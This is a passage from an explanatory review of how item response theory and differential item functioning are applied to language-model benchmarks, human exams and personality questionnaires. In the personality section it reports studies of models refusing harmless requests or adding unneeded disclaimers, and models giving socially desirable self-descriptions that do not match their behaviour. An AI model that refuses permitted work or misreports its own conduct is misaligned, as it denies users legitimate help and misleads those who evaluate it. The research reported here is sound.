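| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 | −0.8 | 2.7 |

The 47.1% on MMLU-Pro is close to the 50% expected by chance, so a lead of less than one point on the full benchmark barely predicts which model leads on the low-DIF items. Among all MMLU-Pro pairs within five points of each other, 23.6% reversed on the low-DIF items, compared with 4.5% on the random ones.

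WinoGrande is the exception, probably partly because it is short. It has 1,267 items, so a one-point gap amounts to about 13 answers, and scoring models on a random half of the items is enough to reverse a third of the near ties. Its items do have DIF. When Zheng and Yang estimated the family effects separately in the two halves of owners, 38.5% of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, against 20% expected by chance. A benchmark's items can therefore have DIF that affects the order of close models no more than shortening the test would.

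The other benchmarks showed similar agreement between the halves, with overlaps of 31.5–38.5%. This makes it unlikely that the DIF scores are mostly noise. The agreement is weaker evidence about the families themselves, because splitting models by owner can still leave closely related models in both halves.

### What lies behind the reversals

One possible explanation is that low-DIF items separate strong from weak models less sharply, so scores on them are less precise. Zheng and Yang tested this by drawing new random sets that also matched the low-DIF items on a measure of discrimination. The excess on the four affected benchmarks fell only slightly, to between 14.2 and 24.0 points.

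Near ties between models of the same family, such as two Llama models or two Qwen models, also reversed more often on low-DIF items than on random items, by about 10 percentage points on all four benchmarks. For near ties between families, the excess was 6.7 to 18.0 points larger. Since family DIF should not especially disturb comparisons within a family, part of the effect must have another cause. A plausible reason is that items on which families differ are also items on which individual models differ in their strengths, so leaving them out changes the balance of abilities in the score.

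The size of the effect also depends on the method used to estimate the abilities. The main analysis used a fast approximation based on matrix decomposition. Zheng and Yang repeated it by fitting a logistic IRT model with several abilities directly to the answers. All four benchmarks still showed an excess, but it fell from 16.9 to 7.5 points on BBH and from 24.4 to 9.2 on MMLU. They did not use this second method to repeat the comparison within families. The new excesses on BBH and MMLU are smaller than the 10 points that the first method found within families alone, so it is unclear whether any of the excess on these two benchmarks is specific to comparisons between families. The evidence for a between-family effect is stronger on MMLU-Pro, where the excess was still 23.1 points.

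No model family gained consistently from the change of items. The same Gemma models gained an average of 2.04 points on MMLU and lost an average of 0.51 on HellaSwag. The study therefore gives no reason to adjust a family's scores by a fixed amount.

Zheng and Yang also looked for what the high-DIF items have in common. They took 50 such items from each benchmark and paired each with an item of similar difficulty from the same subject or task that did not have high DIF. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, labeled all 500 items without being told which had high DIF. The labels covered ten features, including quantitative reasoning, negation, wordplay and computer code. None of the ten differed reliably between the two sets. The largest difference, in content about space and time, was 9.6 percentage points in one model's labels and 0.8 in the other's. If the labels are correct, which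 no human expert checked, this rules out a simple explanation such as the presence of code, but not a more specific one, such as a particular type of chemistry problem.

Swapping each low-DIF item for a discarded item that requires the same abilities in the same proportions would separate the effect of DIF from that of a change in the balance of abilities. Zheng and Yang searched for such matches and found hardly any. Under a strict definition of similarity, the items with a match accounted for 0.2% of the low-DIF score on MMLU-Pro and less than 0.01% on MMLU. On HellaSwag they accounted for 13%, and swapping them left no significant excess of reversals. Under a looser definition, the share on HellaSwag rose to 31%, and the low-DIF items again caused more reversals, by 6.9 points. On most of these benchmarks, the low-DIF items are practically the same as the items with a different mix of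 abilities, so the data cannot separate the two explanations.

That is a good reason for Zheng and Yang's cautious conclusions. They state that the low-DIF items are not a better measure of the construct and that their results do not justify removing the other items. They recommend that anyone who reports a lead of less than one point also show that it holds when the items change.

### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

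HarmBench consists of requests that a safe model should refuse. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HarmBench measures a single trait, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used the answers of 81 models to 398 items from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard on which two language models judge every response. A response passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score. Three other refusal datasets on the leaderboard could not be used for this because models passed 92–94% of their items on average, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

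HarmBench has three types of item: 199 standard items that make direct requests, 99 contextual items that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 copyright items that ask for protected text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and measured how well different IRT models predicted them. The best model with one ability gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 72%. A model with a separate ability for each type raised this to 77%. Strength on standard items correlated at 0.79 with strength on contextual items, but strength on copyright items correlated with these two at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a language model reproduces a song or a book depends mostly on whether it memorized the text. The copyright items explain only part of the improvement, because separating standard from contextual items still improved the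 predictions after the copyright items were removed.

They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel–Haenszel procedure with three bands of ability and a cut-off from 5,000 simulated tables without DIF. The two developers had similar raw pass rates, 86.6% and 88.9%. The test flagged 13 items when they matched all the models on one overall ability, but only 1 when they matched them separately within each of the three types. Logistic regression flagged 17 and 2 items respectively. When they matched within HarmBench's seven subject areas, Mantel–Haenszel flagged 2 items and the regression flagged 5, mostly in cybercrime.

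Stewart and colleagues used the same test to compare 48 closed models with 33 open ones and found no differential item functioning, even though the pass rate was 77.6% for the closed models and 50.7% for the open ones. That gap was impact, meaning a real difference in safety between the groups. The result shows that the method does not flag items merely because one group is safer overall.

On one reading, the 13 flags came from combining different types of request in one score, not from faults in the items. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ in how they handle copyright requests relative to other requests, two models with the same overall level, one from each company, will differ on items of both types, like the two families with equal totals in the example above. Matching within types removes this mismatch, and the flags disappear.

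On the other reading, matching on the narrower score hid real DIF. Suppose the two judges misread something in one developer's style of answering copyright requests, so that all 100 copyright items are 1 unit harder for its models. If models are matched on the overall score, these items look about 0.75 units too hard and the remaining 298 about 0.25 units too easy. If they are matched on the copyright score, the DIF disappears, because the misreading has lowered that score too. The numbers would be exactly the same if the judges were right and the developer's models did comply more often. Stewart and colleagues accept both readings as possible. To decide between them, someone would have to read the responses that the judges marked as failures.

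The drop from 13 to 1 calls for caution because the cut-off was strict, allowing only a 5% chance of any false alarm within a set of items. Under a cut-off that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for each item, the number of flags fell from 94 to 50, while chance alone would produce about 20. Narrower matching therefore removed many of the differences, but not all.

Some of the 13 flags may reflect poor matching if Stewart and colleagues took the overall ability from the one-ability version of the two-parameter model. That model predicted the hidden answers much worse than the simpler Rasch model did, and it also fitted the visible answers worse. Since the Rasch model is a special case of it, it should fit the visible answers at least as well when both fits succeed. The evidence for more than one ability is safer, because they compared the three-ability model with the best one-ability model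 they had.

The groups are also small, and the entries within them are closely related. Anthropic's 11 entries, for instance, include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, each with and without extended thinking.

The same dilemma arises in another form in Zheng and Yang's analysis. If a researcher allows for too few abilities, differences in skill remain in δ and look like DIF. With very many, one of the estimated "abilities" may be little more than a tendency that all Qwen models share, and η then includes real DIF. Choosing the number of abilities by predictive accuracy does not solve this problem, because a shared tendency improves predictions just as much as a genuine ability does.

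### Model families and cohorts on MMLU

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. Their main result concerns whether nine features of a question's text predict its difficulty in the same way in STEM subjects as in all others. These features include the length of the chain of reasoning, the rarity of the words, and the share of named entities (such as people, places and organizations).

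The share of named entities was clearly related to difficulty differently in STEM than in other subjects. In STEM, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with an increase of 0.14 standard deviations in difficulty, while in other subjects there was no such association. The evidence that the nine features as a whole work differently is weaker. Questions from the same subject resemble one another, so the effective sample is closer to 57 subjects than to 14,042 questions, and the strictest test accounting for this gave a p-value of 0.06. The features also explain only about 3% of the variation in difficulty across the whole benchmark.

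This resembles a failure of measurement invariance, but Paquin and Jain compared different groups of questions answered by the same test-takers. Invariance requires that the same question work alike for different groups of test-takers. If names made STEM questions harder and left history questions unaffected, to exactly the same degree for Llama and Mixtral, each question would have one difficulty for both families, and MMLU would be invariant between them despite the contrast between subjects. Conversely, invariance could fail without any contrast between subjects, if the features had the same average effect in both sets of subjects but individual questions favored one family. Paquin and Jain therefore call their result an item-side analogue of invariance and say that it does not establish that invariance fails between models.

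In a separate test of that kind, they compared three model families with a reference group of 319 Llama models, within ten bands of ability. The share of questions with moderate or large DIF (category B or C) was 42.9% for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. Only 4,714 questions, about a third of the benchmark, were in category A for all three families.

Some of these flags are probably false. Models in the same tenth of the ability range can still differ in ability, and the 1,000 leaderboard entries cover only 50 combinations of base family and size, so a family's result may depend on very few base models. Paquin and Jain repeated the test, matching models by their score on the 4,714 category A questions. However, the assumption behind such purification is less safe than usual when so many questions are flagged.

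The share of flagged questions was 7 to 8 percentage points higher in STEM than elsewhere for all three families. A partly separate STEM ability would produce this pattern. STEM makes up 22% of MMLU, so the total score mostly reflects the other subjects. If a family is unusually strong or weak in STEM, the difference will appear mainly on the STEM questions, as with the ten reasoning items in the earlier example.

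However, a separate STEM ability can hardly explain most of the flags for moderate or large DIF, which fell on 30–45% of the questions. Paquin and Jain fitted a statistical model with two abilities, one for STEM and one for everything else, and the two correlated at 0.965. The gap between a model's two abilities had a standard deviation of only 0.19. On a question with a discrimination of 1, a gap of that size gives a Δ of about 0.45, less than half the minimum for category B. Individual model families may differ by more than this, and narrower abilities, such as knowledge of law or medicine, may also matter.

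Paquin and Jain also estimated every question's difficulty twice, once from 99 early models (Pythia, Falcon and Llama-2) and once from 606 more recent ones, including Llama-3, Qwen2 and Gemma. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.832. Estimation error would have limited the correlation to 0.967 even if the difficulties had not changed, so the two sets share about three quarters of their reliably measured variation.

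The correlation shows that the relative difficulty of many questions differs between the cohorts, but it is not a DIF test, because a single correlation doesn't identify particular questions or set a threshold for a meaningful change. One possible cause of the difference is that newer models learned material that older ones had not. Another is statistical. The two-parameter model has no floor for guessing, so it may misestimate the difficulty of hard questions for the weaker early cohort.

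### Modeling the interactions directly

Comparisons of model families start from labels the researcher chose. With other methods, the researcher first looks for any regular pattern in which models succeed on which items, and assigns labels afterward.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, used the latent space item response model, or LSIRM, on 1,348 models and 5,761 BBH items. It adds one term to the Rasch model:

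logit P = θ − b − d

The new term d is the distance between the model and the item on a two-dimensional map. The method estimates the positions from the answers, together with θ and b. Unlike in the Rasch model, a model with a lower θ can be more likely to answer an item correctly than one with a higher θ, if it lies closer to the item.

Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-70B show why this is useful. OpenBuddy answered 3,743 items correctly and Smaug 3,736, yet OpenBuddy did better on adjective order and Smaug on logical deduction with three objects. Both count as Llama models, so comparing families would average this difference away. Such differences may also explain the reversals that Zheng and Yang found within families.

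In several tasks, items with the same correct answer also lay close together on the map, a pattern that has little to do with ability. In Web of Lies, a task with yes-or-no questions, BgGPT was right on all 122 "Yes" items and wrong on all 128 "No" items. Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite results. Models that always give the same answer would produce exactly these results, although the records show only whether each answer was right. Judging by their names, both models derive from Gemma, so their opposite biases would largely cancel in a family average. If most models in one family tended to answer "Yes", a DIF test would flag both "Yes" and "No" items, even though the items differ only in their correct answer.

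Luo and colleagues therefore added a term for each model's tendency to do well or badly on items with a particular correct answer. The grouping of "Yes" and "No" items on the map then became much weaker. Leaving the answer term out of the score moved half of all models by at least 61 places in the ranking. For example, a version of Phi-3-mini and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters had 3,253 and 3,239 correct answers, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right. The Phi model dropped from 396th place to 814th, and the DeepSeek model climbed from 344th to 97th.

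These new ranks are not necessarily better. In a smaller experiment with 17 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues scored multiple-choice answers in two ways, by the letter of the option and by its text. The two rankings correlated at 0.98. After they removed the estimated answer habits from the letter-based scores, the correlation fell to 0.88, although the correction might have been expected to bring the rankings closer together. LSIRM is good at finding patterns worth investigating, but removing one from the score requires a separate argument that it is a nuisance.

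Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) analyzes 16 benchmarks at once, applying IRT with several abilities to the answers of 100 open models to more than 34,000 questions. Without information on what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 interprets as general reasoning and safety. Both reappeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis from scratch.

For most benchmarks the result matched the label, but BBQ was an exception. It tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and developers usually count it as a safety benchmark, but its scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at only −0.06 with safety. If a researcher matched two model families on an overall safety score that included BBQ, the family with better reasoning would appear to have an unfair advantage on the BBQ items. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's copyright questions were much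 less related to safety than its standard and contextual ones. This supports Stewart and colleagues' finding, using a different method and different models.

BenchMIRT's predictions of whether a model would answer an unseen question correctly were right 79% of the time. A simpler rule, which assumes that a model does about as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole, was right 70% of the time. But the dimensions BenchMIRT finds depend on which benchmarks are analysed. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite and the other six measured reasoning, so the safety and reasoning dimensions are unsurprising. A collection of benchmarks in law, medicine and programming would probably yield other dimensions.

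Adding abilities also requires a lot of data. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* tried two and three abilities on 15 small benchmarks. In 27 of the 30 fits, a standard measure of whether independent runs of the algorithm agree was above 1.1, where 1 means full agreement. A researcher with a small benchmark and few models may therefore have reason to suspect a second ability but be unable to estimate it reliably. This adds to the difficulties Jiang and colleagues found with few models even when there is only one ability.

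### Family labels and causes

These studies compared existing groups of models. None of them assigned models to groups or controlled how the models were trained. Zheng and Yang, for example, counted a model as Llama if its name contained "llama". Such a label combines the architecture, the training data, the developer's methods, and the habits of the people who later fine-tuned and uploaded the model. *AI Cartography* (2026), an analysis of more than 4,000 leaderboard models, found that information about who contributed a model explained more of the differences relevant to rank than the type of architecture did.

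Suppose that Qwen models do better on a set of algebra items than Llama models of equal overall ability. Qwen's developer may have used more mathematics in training, or the items may have leaked into its training data. Qwen's usual way of writing answers may suit the scoring program, or hobbyists building mathematics models may prefer to start from Qwen. These would all produce the same δ, but their consequences for the benchmark differ. Extra training in mathematics leaves the items as valid as before, but if the items leaked, success on them no longer demonstrates skill in algebra.

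Zheng and Yang repeated their analysis with only one model per owner and family, without models whose names indicated merging or certain kinds of further training, and with each of the five families left out in turn. The four affected benchmarks showed a significant excess of reversals every time, so the excess did not come from a few prolific owners or a single family. But leaving out Qwen, or all but one of an owner's models, does not separate the effects of training data from those of architecture, because the two still vary together in the remaining models.

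The comparison of early and recent models on MMLU has the same weakness. Pythia and Falcon appear only in the early cohort, and Qwen2 and Gemma only in the recent one, so the comparison confounds changes over time with differences between families. Comparing Llama-2 with Llama-3 would keep the developer constant, but the two differ in training data as well as release date.

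## Comparing people and chatbots on the same questions

AI developers often compare a model's exam results with those of human candidates. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's GRE, SAT and LSAT scores with the distributions of human scores. This assumes that an exam measures the same thing in people and in chatbots. People and chatbots probably differ more than any two model families do. When researchers gave two exams to both people and chatbots, many questions showed DIF. The evidence against invariance is even stronger for personality questionnaires.

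### Why an exam score may not carry over

An exam tests only a small part of what a candidate should be able to do, but examiners can draw wider conclusions from it because skills tend to go together in people. Someone who answers hard questions on contract law can almost certainly tell a real court case from an invented one, so a bar exam doesn't need to test that. A chatbot may have the first ability without the second. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, mention three lawyers whom an American judge sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. They argue that an exam is calibrated on a particular population, and that anyone who uses it on another population needs new evidence that it works there. The SAT, for example, isn't suitable for assessing young children.

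A DIF analysis of people's and chatbots' answers can provide some of the necessary evidence, but it cannot test whether success on the exam correlates with skills outside it.

### Six chatbots on two exams

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026) ran such an analysis on two multiple-choice tests. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took to prepare for their final exam. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, which over 4,800 people took. Both tests included figures and formulas.

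The chatbots were an older and a newer model from each of three companies: GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each model took the test in 20 separate sessions, for a total of 120 runs. In each session, the model received the whole test as a PDF file and returned a list of answers.

On the chemistry test, the students averaged 71% and the chatbots 76%, but the gaps on single items were much larger. On item 6, the students' success rate was 92% and the chatbots' was 48%. On item 17, the students' rate was 48% and the chatbots' was 98%. A difference in overall ability cannot produce large gaps in both directions.

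Zeinfeld and colleagues matched people and chatbots on the rest score, which is the number of right answers on all the other items. They left out people whose rest scores fell outside the chatbots' range. They then tested the items with logistic regression and with the Mantel–Haenszel procedure, which used at most four ability bands. To flag an item with logistic regression, they required a significant difference and a ΔR² of at least 0.035. For Mantel–Haenszel, they required a significant difference that was at least "moderate".

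Their limits for moderate and large DIF were odds ratios of 1.5 and 2. On the ETS scale these equal 0.95 and 1.63, so they only approximate the ETS limits of 1 and 1.5. This makes little difference to which items they flagged, because an item only had to pass the lower limit.

Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged 10 on each test.

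### A probable sign error

The two methods disagree completely about which group the items favor. All 20 items that logistic regression flagged were also flagged by Mantel–Haenszel, every time in the opposite direction. The raw success rates on the chemistry test suggest why:

| Chemistry items | Higher raw success rate | Mantel–Haenszel result | Logistic regression result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 7, 14, 15, 22 | Students | Favors chatbots | Favors students |
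| 11, 21 | Students | Favors chatbots | No flag |
| 12, 16, 17, 19 | Chatbots | Favors students | Favors chatbots |
| 1, 2, 3, 13, 18 | Chatbots | Favors students | No flag |
| 4, 8, 9, 10, 20 | Chatbots | No flag | No flag |

Students had the higher raw rate on eight items, the same eight that the Mantel–Haenszel method marks as favoring chatbots. Matching can reverse a raw gap, but usually only when the groups differ considerably in ability. Here the chatbots' average was slightly higher, so matching should, if anything, have increased the students' advantage on those items.

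A reversed sign convention is a much more likely explanation than a real disagreement. This could happen, for example, if the software used the chatbots as the reference group but the researchers read the results as if the students were the reference group. Zeinfeld and colleagues instead say items 6 and 7 show that DIF analysis can reveal an advantage that raw averages conceal. If the sign is reversed, the two items don't show this, but the main finding is more convincing because the two methods agree on the direction of all 20 items.

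Neither method flagged item 20, although every chatbot run answered it correctly and only 55% of students did. Because the chatbots gave no wrong answers, the estimated odds ratio has no finite logarithm, which may have kept the item out of the results.

### The placebo test and the filter on item quality

To check for false alarms, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with randomly chosen people and repeated both analyses on 50 such datasets per test. Both groups were now random samples of people, so any flagged question was a false alarm. They concluded that Mantel–Haenszel was too noisy to use alone and that logistic regression was far more stable.

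Their counts support this only for the entrance exam, where Mantel–Haenszel raised 67 false alarms in 2,000 item tests (3.4%) and logistic regression raised none. On the chemistry test, Mantel–Haenszel raised 28 in 1,100 (2.5%) and logistic regression raised between 31 and 40 (about 3–4%). All of these overall rates are below the 5% significance level.

Most of the regression's false alarms came from chemistry items 5, 9 and 10, each of which it flagged in 8 to 11 of the 50 datasets. Success on these items barely correlated with students' rest scores (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend using logistic regression only on items with a correlation of at least 0.20, a conventional minimum for item quality. The rule is reasonable, since matching on the rest score helps little when that score hardly predicts success on the item. But they adopted it after seeing which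 items produced false alarms, and the entrance exam provides no test of it because the regression raised no false alarms there.

### Runs are not people

The placebo test shows that ordinary sampling error cannot explain most of the flags. On the entrance exam, Mantel–Haenszel flagged an average of 1.3 items per placebo dataset and 29 in the real comparison. However, each placebo group consisted of different people, while the chatbot group was six models that each took the test 20 times.

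If two runs of the same chatbot have a correlation of 0.5 on an item, the formula given earlier for related models reduces 120 runs to the equivalent of about 11 independent test-takers. A test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 55% for claims about chatbots in general. A better placebo would replace the chatbots with six students and enter each student's answers 20 times.

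The flags are better evidence about these six chatbots as a group, but the group's average may not describe any of them. The 48% success rate on item 6 could mean that every chatbot was right about half the time, or that the three newer ones nearly always succeeded and the three older ones nearly always failed. The distribution of total scores did have two peaks, one for each generation. *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024), an earlier paper on detecting cheating, used person-fit statistics, which measure how unusual a test-taker's pattern of right and wrong answers is. It found that the patterns of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini deviated from those of people and also differed from one another.

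The reported sample sizes are also inconsistent. The placebo groups had 60 members, half the number of chatbot runs. The chatbots' published success rates in chemistry all fit a total of 96 runs instead of 120.

### What two chemistry experts saw

Two chemistry experts reviewed the items that logistic regression had flagged, first separately and then together until they agreed. One of them leads the team that analyzes Israel's national chemistry exam each year. Their comments cover eight items.

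The four items that favored chatbots depended on applying rules consistently. Item 12 was designed to catch students who believe that table salt consists of atoms rather than ions, and item 17 those who forget to count the mass of the whole system. Item 16 involved a series of changes to a solution, and item 19 required assigning oxidation states.

Of the four items that favored students, items 6 and 7 used diagrams of particles, some of which left out the solvent molecules, and items 14 and 15 depended on exact wording. For instance, the statement that one mole of gas has a volume of 25 liters applies only to the gases in the reaction. Item 14 also required a long calculation, which the experts considered another weakness of the chatbots.

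These explanations are plausible but untested. The experts knew which group each item favored before they began, and they did not examine unflagged items, which may contain as many diagrams and subtle phrases. Long calculations are a doubtful explanation because item 16 also had several steps, yet it favored the chatbots. The chatbots' trouble with diagrams may come from how they processed the PDF, in which case it is weak evidence about how well they know chemistry. Zeinfeld and colleagues warn that the newer models may have seen some questions in training, and that the tests may measure several abilities at once.

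### Reverse-worded statements

Personality questionnaires have no right answers. Respondents rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I worry about things", usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Most personality questionnaires used on AI models measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many items are reverse-worded, which exposes respondents who agree with everything. For example, agreement with "I keep my cool" indicates low neuroticism, so an answer of 5 counts as 1.

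Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people. For each respondent, they reversed the scores on reverse-worded items, then subtracted the average of those scores from the average on the other items. The result is 0 for consistent answers and 4 for someone who strongly agrees with everything. People averaged about 0 and GPT-4 scored 0.6, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which often agreed with both a statement and its opposite, scored 1.5. GPT-4 had a stronger tendency to agree than 89% of people, which is still within the human range.

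Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared answers to a 300-item questionnaire from 20,993 people and 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models. They treated each model as one respondent and correlated respondents' average answers to ordinary items with their average answers to reverse-worded ones, before reverse-scoring. A real trait pushes the two averages in opposite directions, whereas a habit of choosing high or low numbers pushes them in the same direction. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across people and from +0.61 to +0.81 across models.

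If traits and habits are independent, habit accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variation, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, this gives 9% in people and 84% in models. The pattern was weaker but still present in the ten proprietary models.

On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to every item scores 4 on ordinary items and 2 on reverse-scored ones. If there are equal numbers of each, it averages 3, as a person with a moderate level of the trait would. An average close to the human one is therefore very weak evidence that the questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people.

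### Tests of the factor structure

Sühr and colleagues also examined whether the questions in another questionnaire, the BFI-2, group into five traits for language models as they do for people. Factor analysis needs answers that vary, but the models gave nearly the same answers every time, so the researchers asked each model to answer all 60 questions as 100 different characters, described by short statements such as "I love to hike". They also tried fixing the first answer instead of assigning a character.

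None of the language models' answers formed five clear groups of items, and only GPT-4's showed a limited separation between ordinary and reverse-worded items. A confirmatory analysis, which tests a structure specified in advance, gave the five-factor structure a comparative fit index of at most 0.58 for the language models, far below the usual minimum of 0.95. Human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short, at 0.71. The contrast is clearer in a version that divides each trait into three parts, where the index was 0.90 for people and at most 0.61 for the language models. When the researchers added a factor for the tendency to agree, the fit became acceptable or nearly acceptable for people, but the calculation did not converge for any language model.

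They did not run the formal test that holds loadings equal across groups, because it requires a factor model that fits each group separately. The models had already failed at the configural level of invariance. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, did not reveal this failure. It was at least 0.90 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people.

Sühr and colleagues' position paper uses a statement about being inventive to illustrate the problem. Its standardized loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a human sample and 0.25 across 100 runs of GPT-4 without assigned characters. This difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because a standardized loading also depends on how much respondents differ in the trait. Suppose the item works identically for both groups, with an unstandardized loading of 0.6 and a residual variance of 0.64. If the standard deviation of open-mindedness is 1 among people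 and 0.35 among the runs, the standardized loading for the runs will be 0.25 even though invariance holds. Repeated runs of one model may well vary this little.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, were able to test measurement invariance formally. They created "twins" by giving newer models information about real people and asking the models to answer as those people would. They then compared the networks of correlations among the answers. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the five-trait grouping however much information it received, and three other models did so in some conditions. But no comparison between people and their twins achieved metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger for the twins. Because the models were imitating particular people, these results do not settle whether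 a model has a personality of its own.

*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) argues that good fit and invariance are hard to achieve even between human populations, so failing such tests reveals little about a model. This is a fair objection to treating any misfit as decisive, but it cannot explain the results of Meyer and colleagues, because a correlation that changes from strongly negative to strongly positive is much more than a slight misfit.

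### Prediction without invariance

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a test that lacks invariance may still predict how models behave. According to the paper, researchers need not check the factor structure if the test is reliable and its scores agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity), differ from measures of other traits (discriminant validity), and predict relevant behavior (criterion validity).

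If models with high extraversion scores reliably wrote more sociable messages, the questionnaire would be useful for choosing a model, whatever the scores meant. But it still would not justify saying that a model is more extraverted than 80% of people, because that comparison requires the same score to mean the same thing for models and people.

To support even the narrower claim, researchers need to measure behavior separately from the questionnaire, across many models in their normal state. Assigning characters to models is not enough, because a model told to be outgoing may describe itself as outgoing and write outgoing messages only because it is following the instruction in both tasks. The questionnaire should also predict the behavior of models that were not used to design it, and do so better than simple facts such as a model's size or its habit of choosing high numbers.

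*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) provides much of this evidence. Contreras wrote 300 questions about behavior typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models 30 times each. The answers formed five consistent factors, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

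The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For caution, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Wordiness had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with so few models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-described wordiness also hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12). These questions were written for chatbots, so the use of traits borrowed from human psychology cannot explain the low correlations. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) likewise found low agreement between profiles from established questionnaires and profiles based on what models were likely to generate. It suggests that models detect what a question measures and give the socially desirable answer.

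The choice of judge also affects the result. Self-descriptions of responsiveness, a broad factor that resembles being a good assistant, correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three language models but at 0.18 with ratings by people. A study that used only AI judges could have reported good predictive validity.

Models differ systematically in how they answer questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models. This component could reflect a real disposition or a shared way of using the answer scale, and only a comparison with the models' behavior could show whether it predicts anything.

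For tests of ability, the predictive argument has better support, at least for ranking models. Sühr and colleagues' position paper cites research in which image classifiers kept their ranking on new versions of well-known test sets, although their accuracy changed. But it adds that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and chatbots have learned from very different material, so a chatbot that beats most candidates on one exam may not do so on another in the same subject.

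## Giving the same models two versions of a question

People and chatbots differ in so many ways that DIF between them has many possible causes. Researchers have more control if they give the same models an original question and a variant, such as a translation or a version with new numbers, because each model then serves as its own comparison. On two translated benchmarks, this design revealed DIF in about a third of the items tested on one and about half on the other. It can also reveal questions that leaked into a model's training data, though other causes can produce the same pattern.

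### A model with items and versions

The design needs two more terms than the Rasch model:

logit P = θ_i + γ_v − b_j − δ_jv

P is the chance that model i succeeds on version v of item j, θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the difficulty of the original item. The new terms are γ_v, the effect of the version on the whole test, and δ_jv, the extra difficulty of one item in that version. Both are 0 for the original. If translation into Thai lowers the log-odds of success by 0.5 on every item, γ is −0.5 and every δ is 0. If an item has a δ of 1, its log-odds fall by a further 1, which is uniform DIF between the two versions.

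Ability and original difficulty are the same on both sides, so they cancel. Going from the original to the variant lowers each model's log-odds by δ − γ.

Suppose 100 models attempt both versions of one item:

| | Pass the variant | Fail the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the original | 60 | 15 |
| Fail the original | 5 | 20 |

The success rate falls from 75% to 65%. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired results, excludes the 80 models whose result did not change and tests whether the other 20 split evenly between gains and losses. Its statistic is (15 − 5)²/(15 + 5), or 5.0, with a p-value of about 0.03. Wrongly treating the data as two separate groups of 100 would give a chi-square of only 2.4 and a p-value of 0.12.

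The fall is significant, but it is not specific to this item if the whole benchmark fell by about 10 points. Under the Rasch model, the ratio of 15 to 5 gives an estimate of ln 3, or 1.10, for δ − γ. If three models lose for every one that gains on the other items too, γ is −1.10 and δ is 0. If gains and losses balance on the other items, γ is 0 and the whole 1.10 is specific to this item. If losses outnumber gains by three to two on the other items, a researcher would expect 12 losses among 20 changes, and chance would produce 15 or more about 13% of the time.

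A researcher cannot fully separate γ from δ using the answers alone, because adding 0.5 to γ and to every δ leaves all the predictions the same. The researcher has to assume that some anchor items, or the typical item, did not shift. The formula also assumes that a version affects every model equally. If Thai is harder for some models than for others of equal ability, the formula needs another term for each model's skill in Thai.

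### Translated benchmarks

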